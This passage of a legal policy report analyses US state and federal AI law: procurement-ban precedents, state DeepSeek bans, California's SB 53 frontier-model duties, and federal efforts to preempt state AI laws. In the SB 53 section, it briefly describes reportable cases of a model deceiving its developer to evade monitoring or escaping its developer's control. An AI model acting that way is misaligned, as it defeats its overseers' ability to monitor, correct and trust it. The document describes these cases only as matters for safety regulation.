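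The State of Illinois' complaint, *Illinois v Trump Administration* (2026), alleges that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times since mid-2025, that people cannot refuse a scan, and that the department keeps the images for 15 years, even those of US citizens. It also alleges that agents in Chicago handcuffed Jesus Gutierrez, a citizen walking home from the gym without identification, and accepted his citizenship only after scanning his face.

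Illinois argued that Congress had authorised the department to collect biometric data only in limited circumstances, such as visa applications, border crossings and deportation proceedings. This argument avoids the immunity problem because it does not require the court to apply state law to federal officers. The state also argued that the scans negated the privacy protections in its own constitution and statutes, and that argument does raise the immunity problem.

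Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the suit on 30 November 2026 without deciding whether the scans were lawful. She found that Illinois and Chicago lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because many agents had left before the state and city sued and any future misconduct was speculative, according to The Chicago Focal's *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026). She gave them until 1 February 2027 to refile and advised them to challenge only policies in which they had a direct interest and which agents were actively enforcing.

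For Mobile Fortify, Illinois would have to show that agents are still scanning people in the state and that this harms the state itself as well as the people scanned. Gutierrez could sue over his own scan without proving any harm to Illinois, but to get an order against future scans he would have to show that agents were likely to scan him again.

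## State purchasing bans in court: Wisconsin, Massachusetts and DeepSeek

States are usually free to refuse to buy a product, but the Supreme Court has struck down two such refusals, by Wisconsin in 1986 and Massachusetts in 2000. Since January 2025, several states have barred their staff from using the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and California is working on conditions for companies that sell AI to the state. The legality of these newer measures depends largely on how closely they resemble the two the Court struck down.

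### Wisconsin's list of labour law violators

A Wisconsin law that took effect in May 1980 barred state officials from buying anything made or sold by firms listed for repeatedly breaking the National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on unions. The state listed a firm for three years once courts had enforced findings against it in three separate cases within five years. The ban had exceptions for emergencies and for maintaining equipment the state already had.

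Wisconsin put Illinois-based Gould Inc. on the list in 1982. Courts had enforced four orders against Gould's divisions, but none of the divisions was in Wisconsin and Gould no longer owned any of them. Wisconsin refused to sign new contracts with the company until 1985. It also stopped buying other firms' products that contained Gould components.

Gould sued and won in every court. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry, Labor and Human Relations v. Gould Inc.* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the National Labor Relations Act displaced the Wisconsin statute. Congress had put a single agency, the National Labor Relations Board, in charge of enforcing the act. Earlier cases had established that states may not add their own penalties for conduct the act forbids, even when they agree that the conduct is wrong.

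Wisconsin accepted that it could not have forbidden its residents from trading with the listed firms, but argued that spending its own money was different. The Court called this "a distinction without a difference" in this case because the state had conceded that the law was meant to deter violations.

The Board generally orders employers to remedy violations rather than punishing them, so Wisconsin was adding a punishment that Congress had withheld. The result could be unfair, as one of Gould's violations shows. An employer that thinks the Board wrongly approved a union election cannot appeal directly. It has to refuse to bargain, wait for the Board to act against it and then challenge the order in court. Gould had done this in one case and lost, and Wisconsin counted the loss against it.

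Four other states had passed similar laws by then, and the Court thought each one further weakened the Board's control. It did not forbid states to consider labour matters when they buy. It also left room for policies that affect federal labour law only marginally, for matters of deep local concern and for choices that Congress had left to the states. Wisconsin's list fitted none of these exceptions, and the Court saw no plausible way to defend it as a response to the state's own purchasing needs.

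### Massachusetts and the Burma boycott

Massachusetts passed its law in June 1996, when a military government ruled Burma. State bodies generally could not buy from companies listed as doing business there, except for medical supplies and essential purchases that would otherwise attract too few bids. A listed company could also win a contract if every unlisted rival's bid was more than 10 per cent higher.

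Three months later Congress imposed sanctions of its own. It ended most aid to the Burmese government, let the president ban new American investment under certain conditions, and let him waive any of the sanctions for national security reasons. It also told him to develop a joint strategy on Burma with other countries. President Clinton banned new investment in May 1997.

The National Foreign Trade Council, an association of companies in foreign commerce, sued in 1998. Thirty-four of its members were on the Massachusetts list, and three members had left Burma since the state law passed. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the federal sanctions displaced the state law. No justice dissented, though two did not join the main opinion.

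The Court found that the boycott weakened the president's bargaining position, because he could offer to lift the federal sanctions if Burma improved, but not the Massachusetts boycott, which had no expiry date. Massachusetts also penalised companies that Congress had chosen to spare, such as foreign firms and American firms with existing investments. Japan and the European Union had complained about the boycott to the World Trade Organization, and American diplomats testified that their talks with European officials were often about Massachusetts instead of Burma.

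Massachusetts replied that it shared Congress's goal and that some companies could comply with both laws. The Court did not think a common goal was enough when the methods conflicted. The U.S. Department of Justice had made the same argument in its brief, *Natsios v. National Foreign Trade Council*. The state also pointed out that Congress had known about the Massachusetts law and not overridden it. The Court answered that Congress may stay silent because it expects courts to apply the ordinary rules on conflicts.

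The Supreme Court decided *Crosby* narrowly. It did not decide whether, as a lower court had also ruled, Massachusetts had intruded on the federal government's power over foreign affairs and violated the Constitution's limits on state interference with foreign commerce. Spiro (2000), in *U.S. Supreme Court Knocks Down State Burma Law*, therefore thought the case unlikely to be the final word on state foreign policy. The Court has not settled whether a state may boycott companies over their dealings with a foreign government when Congress has passed no sanctions.

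### What separates buying from regulating

Between the two cases, the Supreme Court explained in *Boston Harbor* how the Massachusetts agency's union agreement differed from Wisconsin's list. The agreement was for a single construction project. Wisconsin had excluded firms for conduct unrelated to how they performed their state contracts, in order to change that conduct.

Private buyers sometimes boycott a supplier on principle. The Court accepted that such a boycott is also an attempt to "regulate" the supplier, but the Supremacy Clause restricts only governments.

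Courts can strike down a state's spending condition even if it applies only to the state's own money. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Brown* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a California law that barred employers from using certain state funds to argue for or against unions. Employers could still campaign with their own money. The Court struck down the restrictions because California was pursuing a labour policy, and Congress had meant to leave debate about unions free.

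A condition can cover many projects and still count as purchasing. OnLabor's *Notable Decision* discusses a 2013 case in which a federal appeals court upheld a Michigan law that stopped public bodies from requiring union agreements on their building projects. The court accepted that Michigan was trying to buy construction more efficiently.

A state purchasing rule that amounts to regulation is unlawful only if it conflicts with another law. Wisconsin lost because its rule conflicted with the National Labor Relations Act, and Massachusetts lost because its rule conflicted with the federal sanctions on Burma. The Constitution can also limit purchasing directly. The *Gould* opinion cited cases in which governments had dismissed public employees over their politics or speech, something a private employer could often do. California could not drop xAI simply because it disliked Elon Musk's opinions,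 for the same reason that Anthropic could sue the Pentagon for retaliation.

### DeepSeek on government devices

DeepSeek's chatbot became famous in January 2025. On 31 January, Texas became the first state to ban it from state-issued devices. Governor Greg Abbott said Texas would not let the Chinese Communist Party infiltrate its critical infrastructure through "data-harvesting" apps (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Announces Ban On Chinese AI, Social Media Apps*). New York and Virginia banned it in February, and other states followed, including Iowa, Tennessee and Alabama, according to BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek*. More than half of the states had already banned TikTok from their devices, according to Government Technology.

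The concern was mostly about data. DeepSeek openly stores what it collects from users on servers in China, according to Tech.co's *NY State First To Ban DeepSeek From Government Devices*. But DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so anyone can run a copy on an American server that sends nothing to China. Most of the early bans deal with the app and leave such copies in doubt:

| Rule | What it bars | Does it cover a copy of the model on an American server? |
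|---|---|---|
| Texas, January 2025 | Chinese AI and social media apps, including DeepSeek, on state-issued devices | Probably not, if staff reach it through another program |
| New York, February 2025 | Downloading the DeepSeek app on devices and networks that the state's technology office manages | Probably not |
| Virginia, February 2025 | Using the app on state-issued devices, and downloading or accessing it on state networks | Probably not |
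| Alabama, 2025 | DeepSeek, the Chinese-founded AI agent Manus and "similar harmful technologies" on state devices and networks | Unclear |
| Bureaus of the US Commerce Department, March 2025 | Any applications, desktop apps or websites "related to DeepSeek" | Unclear |

Virginia's wording comes from the National Law Review's *Three States Ban DeepSeek Use on State Devices and Networks*, and Alabama's from a Government Technology report on a memo by Governor Kay Ivey. A researcher at a Virginia public university who runs DeepSeek's weights on a rented American computer is not obviously using "the DeepSeek AI application", though a cautious university might forbid it anyway.

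Federal agencies each made their own rules. The Pentagon's information systems agency blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025 after reports that employees had used it on Pentagon devices, and the Navy told its personnel not to use it. Reuters could not determine how far the bans extended across the government (*US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*).

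Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, introduced a bill in February 2025 to ban DeepSeek from all federal devices, as Fortune's *A new bill would ban DeepSeek from government devices* (2025) reported. They also wrote to 47 governors and the mayor of Washington, D.C., warning them about DeepSeek, according to StateTech's *These States Have Banned DeepSeek* (2025). The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. In the spring of 2025, a Texas state employee therefore had a clearer rule than many federal employees, whose rules depended on their agency.

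The state bans target a Chinese company, so *Crosby* is the obvious precedent for a challenge. But in that case Massachusetts objected to what the sellers did in Burma, not to their goods. Texas and Virginia object to the product itself, because an employee who types a resident's details into DeepSeek's app sends them to China. Many private companies would ban the app from their laptops for the same reason, so under *Boston Harbor* a court should treat the states as owners looking after their own equipment.

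A challenger would also have to find a federal statute that the bans obstruct. Congress has not set national terms for dealing with DeepSeek as it did for Burma, and the federal agencies that have acted sided with the states. That could change if Congress imposed sanctions on Chinese AI companies and let the president lift them in return for concessions. A state ban that stayed in place after the president lifted the sanctions would then raise the problem in *Crosby*. It would still be easier to defend than the Burma boycott if the state could show that it was protecting its own data.

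No court appears to have ruled on a DeepSeek ban. The closest ruling came in December 2023, when a federal judge upheld Texas's ban on TikTok for state employees, including staff at public universities, rejecting a claim that it violated free speech.

Texas has since gone further, adding 26 names to its list of prohibited technologies in January 2026, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Updates Texas’ Prohibited Technologies List* (2026). They include the AI developers Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax, the router maker TP-Link, the television maker Hisense and the clothing retailer Shein. Most entries are companies rather than particular apps, so a Texas agency could reasonably conclude that it may not run Moonshot's published weights even on its own servers.

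The data argument is weaker for a model that runs on a Texas server, but a buyer may still worry about censored answers or hidden flaws. Courts do not require purchasers to be right about every risk. Texas would have a much weaker case if it refused to buy office chairs from a furniture company because the company's designers used DeepSeek. Like the Burma boycott, such a rule would use the state's purchases to influence what a supplier does elsewhere.

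### California's certificates for AI suppliers

The certificates in section 1 of Newsom's Executive Order N-5-26, in which suppliers would explain their safeguards against misuse, are harder to classify. State agencies had until 28 July 2026 to submit the recommendations Newsom requested, but California does not appear to have published any by early December. Newsom's next order on AI, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) of 18 September, refers to the March order but mentions no results from it.

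So far, companies have little to challenge. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls the order legally modest because it asks only for recommendations. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the order is directed at state agencies, and that companies would face new duties once agencies wrote the requirements into contracts.

Several commentators see the order as a way to regulate AI companies through state purchasing. In *California Executive Order Expands AI Oversight Through State Procurement* (2026), Morgan Lewis expects the certificates to work as "de facto regulatory obligations" for companies that want the state's business. The Government Contractor (2026), a procurement law journal, expects them to influence AI companies' policies nationally or even globally. The Bloomberg Government commentary *California AI Order's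 Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* welcomed the order as faster than legislation.

The preamble to California's order supports this view, describing public procurement as "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior". A company's lawyers would certainly quote that description, since Wisconsin lost in *Gould* partly because it had conceded its aim.

However, a state's purchasing does not become regulation just because it influences the market. A state with a large budget influences its suppliers whenever it asks for anything unusual. In *Boston Harbor* the Court accepted that non-union contractors might have to change their normal practices to win the work, and noted that they could look for other customers.

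A court would look more closely at whether a certificate concerned the product that California was buying. If the state wanted a chatbot to advise people who claim unemployment benefits, any careful buyer would ask how the developer tests it for bias against some claimants. If the state were instead buying a translation tool, it might ask whether the company's separate image generator can produce sexual pictures of real people. The answer would tell California something about the company's general standards, but it would have little to do with the translation tool. If the state then refused to buy because of the answer, the case would begin to look like *Gould*.

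Congress has also not passed an AI statute comparable to the National Labor Relations Act that the certificates could conflict with. Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* suggests that the federal government might challenge the requirements as "onerous", the word President Trump used in December 2025 for the state AI laws he wanted to attack. But a presidential order on its own does not displace state requirements, and Trump had exempted state procurement from the bill he asked his advisers to draft.

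The federal government also attaches conditions to its own AI purchases. According to Morgan Lewis, Trump has ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow "Unbiased AI Principles", and the White House budget office issued detailed requirements in December 2025. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported on 1 October 2026 that the General Services Administration had released terms that agencies could use immediately, before the formal rulemaking.

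A developer might find it hard to satisfy both California and the federal government with one model if they define bias differently. Government contractors already have this problem with diversity programmes, which the federal government has prohibited and some states still require. The federal terms apply to federal contracts and do not override conditions in California's own contracts.

### Excluding firms after a court ruling

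Section 3 of the order concerns keeping out firms "judicially determined to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties", and it is much closer to the law that failed in *Gould*:

| | Wisconsin's law | Section 3 of California's order |
|---|---|---|
| What leads to exclusion | Court-enforced findings in three cases within five years | A court's finding that the firm unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties |
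| Which law the firm has broken | One federal statute, the National Labor Relations Act | Possibly many federal and state laws, on subjects such as speech, voting, discrimination and surveillance |
| Who normally enforces that law | One federal agency with exclusive control | Usually several bodies, including states and private plaintiffs |
| What happens to the firm | Automatic exclusion for three years | Not yet decided, but could include suspension or ineligibility |

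Both measures punish a firm for something it did to other people, perhaps in another state. California's strongest argument is that Congress rarely reserves privacy and civil rights enforcement for the federal government. Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work, expressly allows for state laws, and many states enforce their own privacy statutes. If a court found that a company had violated California's privacy law, excluding it from state contracts would be a further state penalty for breaking a state law, and *Gould* would not apply. California would have to be more careful about violations of federal law, because Congress may have meant the penalties in some statutes to be the only ones.

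The state could make section 3 easier to defend in court by letting officials judge each case. Public buyers commonly ask whether a bidder is honest and able to do the work. A company that misused personal data is a poor choice to run a patient database, and a private hospital could refuse to hire it for that reason. An automatic ban would be harder to defend, especially if it covered every product and ignored any changes the company had made since. Wisconsin's ban ignored such changes, as it punished Gould for the conduct of divisions it no longer owned.

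The phrase "judicially determined" would also have odd results. Clearview's settlement in Illinois would probably not count, since no judge had ruled against the company, but a company that fought a similar case to the end and lost could be excluded. Section 3 would therefore give firms that want state contracts another reason to settle.

Newsom's certificates would cover unlawful detention and surveillance, so they could affect federal contractors. Asking every bidder the same question should be lawful, but a rule that excluded companies for working with federal immigration agencies would probably fail under *United States v. Washington*.

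### Could federal law stop a state from buying?

The Pentagon still excludes Claude under Section 4713, while California buys it. Neither that statute nor Section 3252 restricts state purchases, so to challenge California's, the federal government would have to argue that they obstruct the purpose of the designation.

In *Crosby*, the Court thought it unlikely that Congress would let the president suspend sanctions on national security grounds and also let Massachusetts "act at odds with the President's judgment of what national security requires". Government lawyers could make the same point about a state that buys from a supplier the Pentagon has found to be a risk.

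The comparison is limited because Congress had given the president control over US economic pressure on Burma, and the boycott interfered directly with that pressure, whereas sections 3252 and 4713 let agencies protect their own systems. A California clerk who uses Claude to summarise letters does not make any Pentagon system less safe. A designation is also not a finding that a product is too dangerous for anyone to use.

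Morgan Lewis sees a greater risk of a preemption challenge when California departs from a federal designation in a contract that uses federal money. But under the general federal grant rules (2 CFR 200.317), states spending grant money follow the same purchasing procedures they use for their own funds. They must also follow some specific federal restrictions, such as the one on Huawei equipment, though none of these covers Claude.

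Congress would therefore have to pass a new law to stop the purchases. Massachusetts conceded in *Crosby* that Congress can override a state purchasing law. But that case concerned a state's refusal to buy, and striking down the state's law let companies compete for its business again. Congress would need a different kind of statute to forbid a state to buy something.

Congress could ban a model for everyone, including state agencies. A law that barred only state governments from buying Claude would probably be invalid under *Murphy*, because it would be an order to the states. Congress might instead forbid Anthropic to sell to state governments. Such a law would regulate a private company, as *Murphy* requires, but its whole purpose would be to control what states buy. No court has decided whether Congress may do this, or whether a Pentagon designation can affect a state's purchases.

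## California's frontier AI law and the federal effort to override state AI laws

California buys Claude, but it also regulates Anthropic and every other developer of frontier models through a 2025 law called SB 53. The market participant rule does not protect that law, because a state that sets duties for a whole industry is acting as a regulator. President Trump has asked Congress to override state AI laws, and SB 53 would be an obvious candidate. In 2026, the Justice Department began siding with companies that challenge state AI laws in court.

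### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, keep the ability to shut a model down completely and hire outside auditors. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it regulated models based on their cost and size without considering whether they were used in risky settings. He then convened a group of experts whose work shaped SB 53, which he signed on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, SB 53 omits the "kill switch" and third-party audits in earlier proposals.

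### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA, a public database of AI laws, reproduces its text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations for its original training and 3 × 10²⁵ for later reinforcement learning is a frontier model, although neither stage alone would reach the threshold.

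Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A developer whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

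| Duty | Who has it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | Review every year; publish material changes within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments | No later than the model's deployment |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
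| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

SB 53 requires each large developer to publish its own safety framework, but sets no level of safety that models must reach. The framework explains how the developer decides that a model could be dangerous, what it does then and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, which gives companies some reason to promise little, although anyone can read what they have promised.

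Developers report incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates responses to disasters such as wildfires. Most reportable incidents involve actual harm, such as an injury after someone steals a model's weights. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

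The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office may pass them to the federal government after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security, so California has a way to warn federal officials about a model. From 2027 the office must also publish an anonymised summary of the reports each year.

A developer may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of SB 53, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In court, the employee only has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway.

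Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty for failing to do so. For a company with billions in revenue, $1 million is a small sum, and the publicity of a lawsuit would probably matter more.

### Following a federal standard instead

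The legislature expected federal rules to overlap with SB 53, so the law lets developers report critical safety incidents under a federal standard instead of California's. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. If a developer declares that it will follow the designated standard, California treats it as complying with the state's reporting rules for as long as it follows that standard.

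Suppose CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, issued guidance asking developers to report serious incidents to it within ten days, and emergencies within 24 hours. If California designated the guidance, a developer could choose to report only to CAISI, because the federal standard does not have to require a copy for California. But a developer that chose this option and reported a serious incident on the twelfth day would violate SB 53, even though California's own limit is 15 days. California could therefore enforce voluntary federal guidance against the companies that opted into it.

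This option covers only incident reporting. A developer that followed the federal standard would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports and protect whistleblowers. However, California could lose direct information about incidents at the largest companies and would have to rely on federal officials for it.

SB 53 makes a smaller allowance for federal law in its definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's technology department must recommend whether to change definitions such as "frontier model". Its recommendations must match any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as this is consistent with the act's purposes.

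### The exception for federal contracts

Section 5 releases a frontier developer from any SB 53 duty that "strictly conflicts" with its contract with a federal body. The act does not define a strict conflict. The natural reading is that the developer must still meet the duty, even if doing so is inconvenient, unless that would make it impossible to perform the contract.

The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". The legislature added that exemption by amendment, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. If the Pentagon lawfully used a frontier model in a military operation that killed more than 50 people, the developer would not have to assess that use as a catastrophic risk.

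As an example of the contract exception, suppose a large frontier developer fine-tunes its best public model for a federal intelligence agency, and the changes count as a substantial modification. The contract forbids the company from telling anyone outside the federal government that the adapted model exists, what it can do or how it has performed.

| SB 53 duty | What falls away | What remains |
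|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Any need to mention the adapted model in public | Publishing the framework, and following it for the adapted model too |
| Transparency report | The report on the adapted model, since even a redacted one would reveal that the model exists | The report on the public model it came from |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | The parts about the adapted model | The parts about all other models |
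| Incident reports | Reports to California about the adapted model | A 24-hour warning to a suitable federal authority in an emergency; a report to California if the same fault appears in the public model |
| Whistleblower protection | An employee's right to take the agency's secrets to the state attorney general | The right to go to a federal authority or a responsible manager, and the ban on retaliation |
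| Ban on false statements about risk | Nothing | All of it |

If the agency had announced the model and the secrecy clause covered only its uses and test results, the company would have to publish a transparency report with those parts redacted. SB 53 allows redactions necessary for national security, but the company must describe and justify them as far as secrecy permits and keep the unredacted report for five years.

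The contract could also conflict with the company's own framework. If the framework promised that every model would refuse to help with certain weapons, but the agency's contract required a model that helped, the company would not have to keep the promise for that model. A careful company would avoid this by describing its government models separately from the start, much as Anthropic had a separate usage policy for Claude Gov.

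SB 53's exception covers contracts "between a federal government entity and a frontier developer". Agencies often get AI models through a cloud provider or defence contractor, and the developer then has no contract with the agency. As written, the exception would not cover the developer's confidentiality agreement with that supplier, so SB 53 would still apply. The developer could use redactions, and it could rely on another clause of section 5, under which the act yields to any federal law that preempts it. Federal rules on classified information would take precedence over SB 53 in any case.

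One objection to the exception is that it lets the agency and the developer write their own exemption. A developer that wants to avoid a transparency report has a reason to ask for a broad secrecy clause, and California may never learn that the clause exists. But a state that demanded details of an intelligence agency's tools would be interfering with federal operations, and a court would probably stop it even if SB 53 had no exception. Including the exception made the rest of the law easier for California to defend.

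### The failed moratorium and the December 2025 order

In May 2025, while California was writing SB 53, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models or automated decisions. The Senate reworked the ban as a condition on broadband money, but on 1 July it voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans had opposed it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate, voted with the majority after a compromise had collapsed, so opposition was weaker than the tally suggests.

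Trump then turned to executive power. His order of 11 December 2025, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has several parts that could affect a law like SB 53:

- The Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force, due within 30 days, could argue for example that a state law burdens interstate commerce or that existing federal rules preempt it.
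- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. The list had to include laws that make models alter truthful outputs, or that compel disclosures in breach of the First Amendment.
- Besides losing some broadband money, a state with such laws might have to promise not to enforce them while it receives certain discretionary grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state laws.

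SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, so the First Amendment theory and the planned federal standard are the most relevant to it. Courts are fairly willing to let governments require businesses to publish plain facts about their products. But a developer's assessment of whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon is partly a matter of opinion, and a company could argue that California may not force it to publish one. California could reply that SB 53 only requires companies to summarise assessments they carry out under their own frameworks.

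A federal disclosure standard would need statutory authority. Congress gave the Federal Communications Commission power over communications by wire and radio, which probably does not cover the safety testing of AI models.

States continued to legislate after the order. In June 2026, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly doing what the president had warned them against. Connecticut, for example, now requires employers to disclose in layoff notices whether AI was involved, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026).

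### The Colorado lawsuit

The first court test of the order concerned Colorado, which in 2024 had passed SB 205, the broadest AI law of any state. The law required companies that make or use AI systems for important decisions, such as those on jobs, housing and loans, to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. In the preamble to his order, Trump cited the law as an example of state overreach, saying it could force models to give false results to treat groups equally.

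xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court on 9 April 2026. According to the National Law Review, the company argued that the law would make developers re-engineer their models to express views the state preferred. It relied on the First Amendment, due process, equal protection and the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that limits how far states may burden trade with other states. All four are constitutional arguments. xAI did not claim that a federal AI statute preempted Colorado's law, and there was no such statute to cite.

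Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* described this as the Trump administration's first move in court to limit states' power over AI. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* suggested it might be the start of a wider campaign, since attempts in Congress to preempt state laws had failed.

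Almost at once, all three parties asked the court to pause the case because Colorado's legislators might replace the law. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the pause on 27 April in a U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado *Minute Order* (2026). Under the parties' agreement, xAI would wait to ask for an injunction until Weiser had written rules for the law or its successor. Colorado would not investigate or penalise alleged violations up to 14 days after the court's decision on that request, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The court did not rule on whether the law was constitutional.

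Colorado then repealed SB 205 and replaced it with SB 26-189, a law on automated decision-making technology that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Weiser scheduled a hearing on its rules for 26 October 2026, and according to Mills the suspension of enforcement was still in place earlier that month. SB 205 remained a federal target after its repeal, and *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a new federal proposal still mentioned the law by name.

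Colorado withdrew SB 205 after the federal government attacked it, but the lawsuit was not the only reason. Legislators had postponed the law from February to June 2026, months before xAI sued, because many of them thought it needed changes. The Justice Department could ask a judge to block the law, but only the legislature could repeal it.

xAI had less success in Minnesota, which banned AI tools for making realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. The company sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it restricted free speech. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported in August. The judge refused to block the ban on 4 September, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, mainly because xAI had waited three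 months after the law passed to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed the same day. As in Colorado, the main constitutional question remains open.

The December order makes an exception for child safety laws, but its exceptions limit only the bill that Trump asked his advisers to draft, not the Justice Department's litigation. The exception therefore doesn't rule out the Minnesota filing, even though the ban protects children along with adults.

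### The bills in Congress

In March 2026 the White House published the legislative framework that the December order had called for. In it, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers for what other people do with their models. States would keep their general laws against fraud and their power to decide where data centres may be built.

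Members of Congress have since written several bills and drafts of their own. Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI proposals in the House and Senate by September (*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Three of them matter most for SB 53.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in early June. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and required frontier developers to prepare risk plans before releasing models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the draft's wording could displace three state laws on frontier developers, including SB 53. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers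 of advanced AI.

In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill. It would prevent states from "imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers" over catastrophic risks from frontier models, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The word "new" might spare SB 53, which is already in force. But the bill's supporters probably do not expect states to keep running parallel systems, since Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor from California, promoted it as a uniform standard in place of fifty state ones.

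The FRONTIER Act would also add protections that SB 53 lacks. It would require independent assessments of the developers it covers, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, whereas SB 53 only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. It would let the federal government restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a company that defied such an order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day.

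That power would have limits. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government had to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order. No federal official could restrict a frontier model for imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. Anthropic had none of these protections in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by letter. The department might still be able to avoid them by describing its concern as ordinary national security, as its letter about Fable 5 did.

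By September, Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws, and let the federal government block unsafe models.

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act was still before two House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the states' differing laws will remain but that a federal standard could follow. A bill to create that standard would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

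### What the proposals leave to states as buyers

For a conflict like the one over Claude, it matters whether a federal law would also cover a state's own purchases. Four of the proposals deal with this differently:

| Proposal | Treatment of a state's own buying and use of AI |
|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | Spared procurement rules only if they streamlined buying in order to speed up the adoption of AI |
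| Trump's order, December 2025 | The draft bill may not override lawful state laws on "State government procurement and use of AI" |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Spares state rules on the state's own use of AI, including procurement and services such as policing and schools |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Overrides duties that states place on developers over catastrophic risk; an ordinary purchase places none |

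The House moratorium could have threatened state device bans. Texas's rule against DeepSeek would have fallen outside the exception for rules that speed up AI adoption, so Texas would have had to argue that a rule for its own staff does not regulate AI at all. That argument would probably have succeeded, since Congress is unlikely to have wanted to dictate which apps a state must let its employees use.

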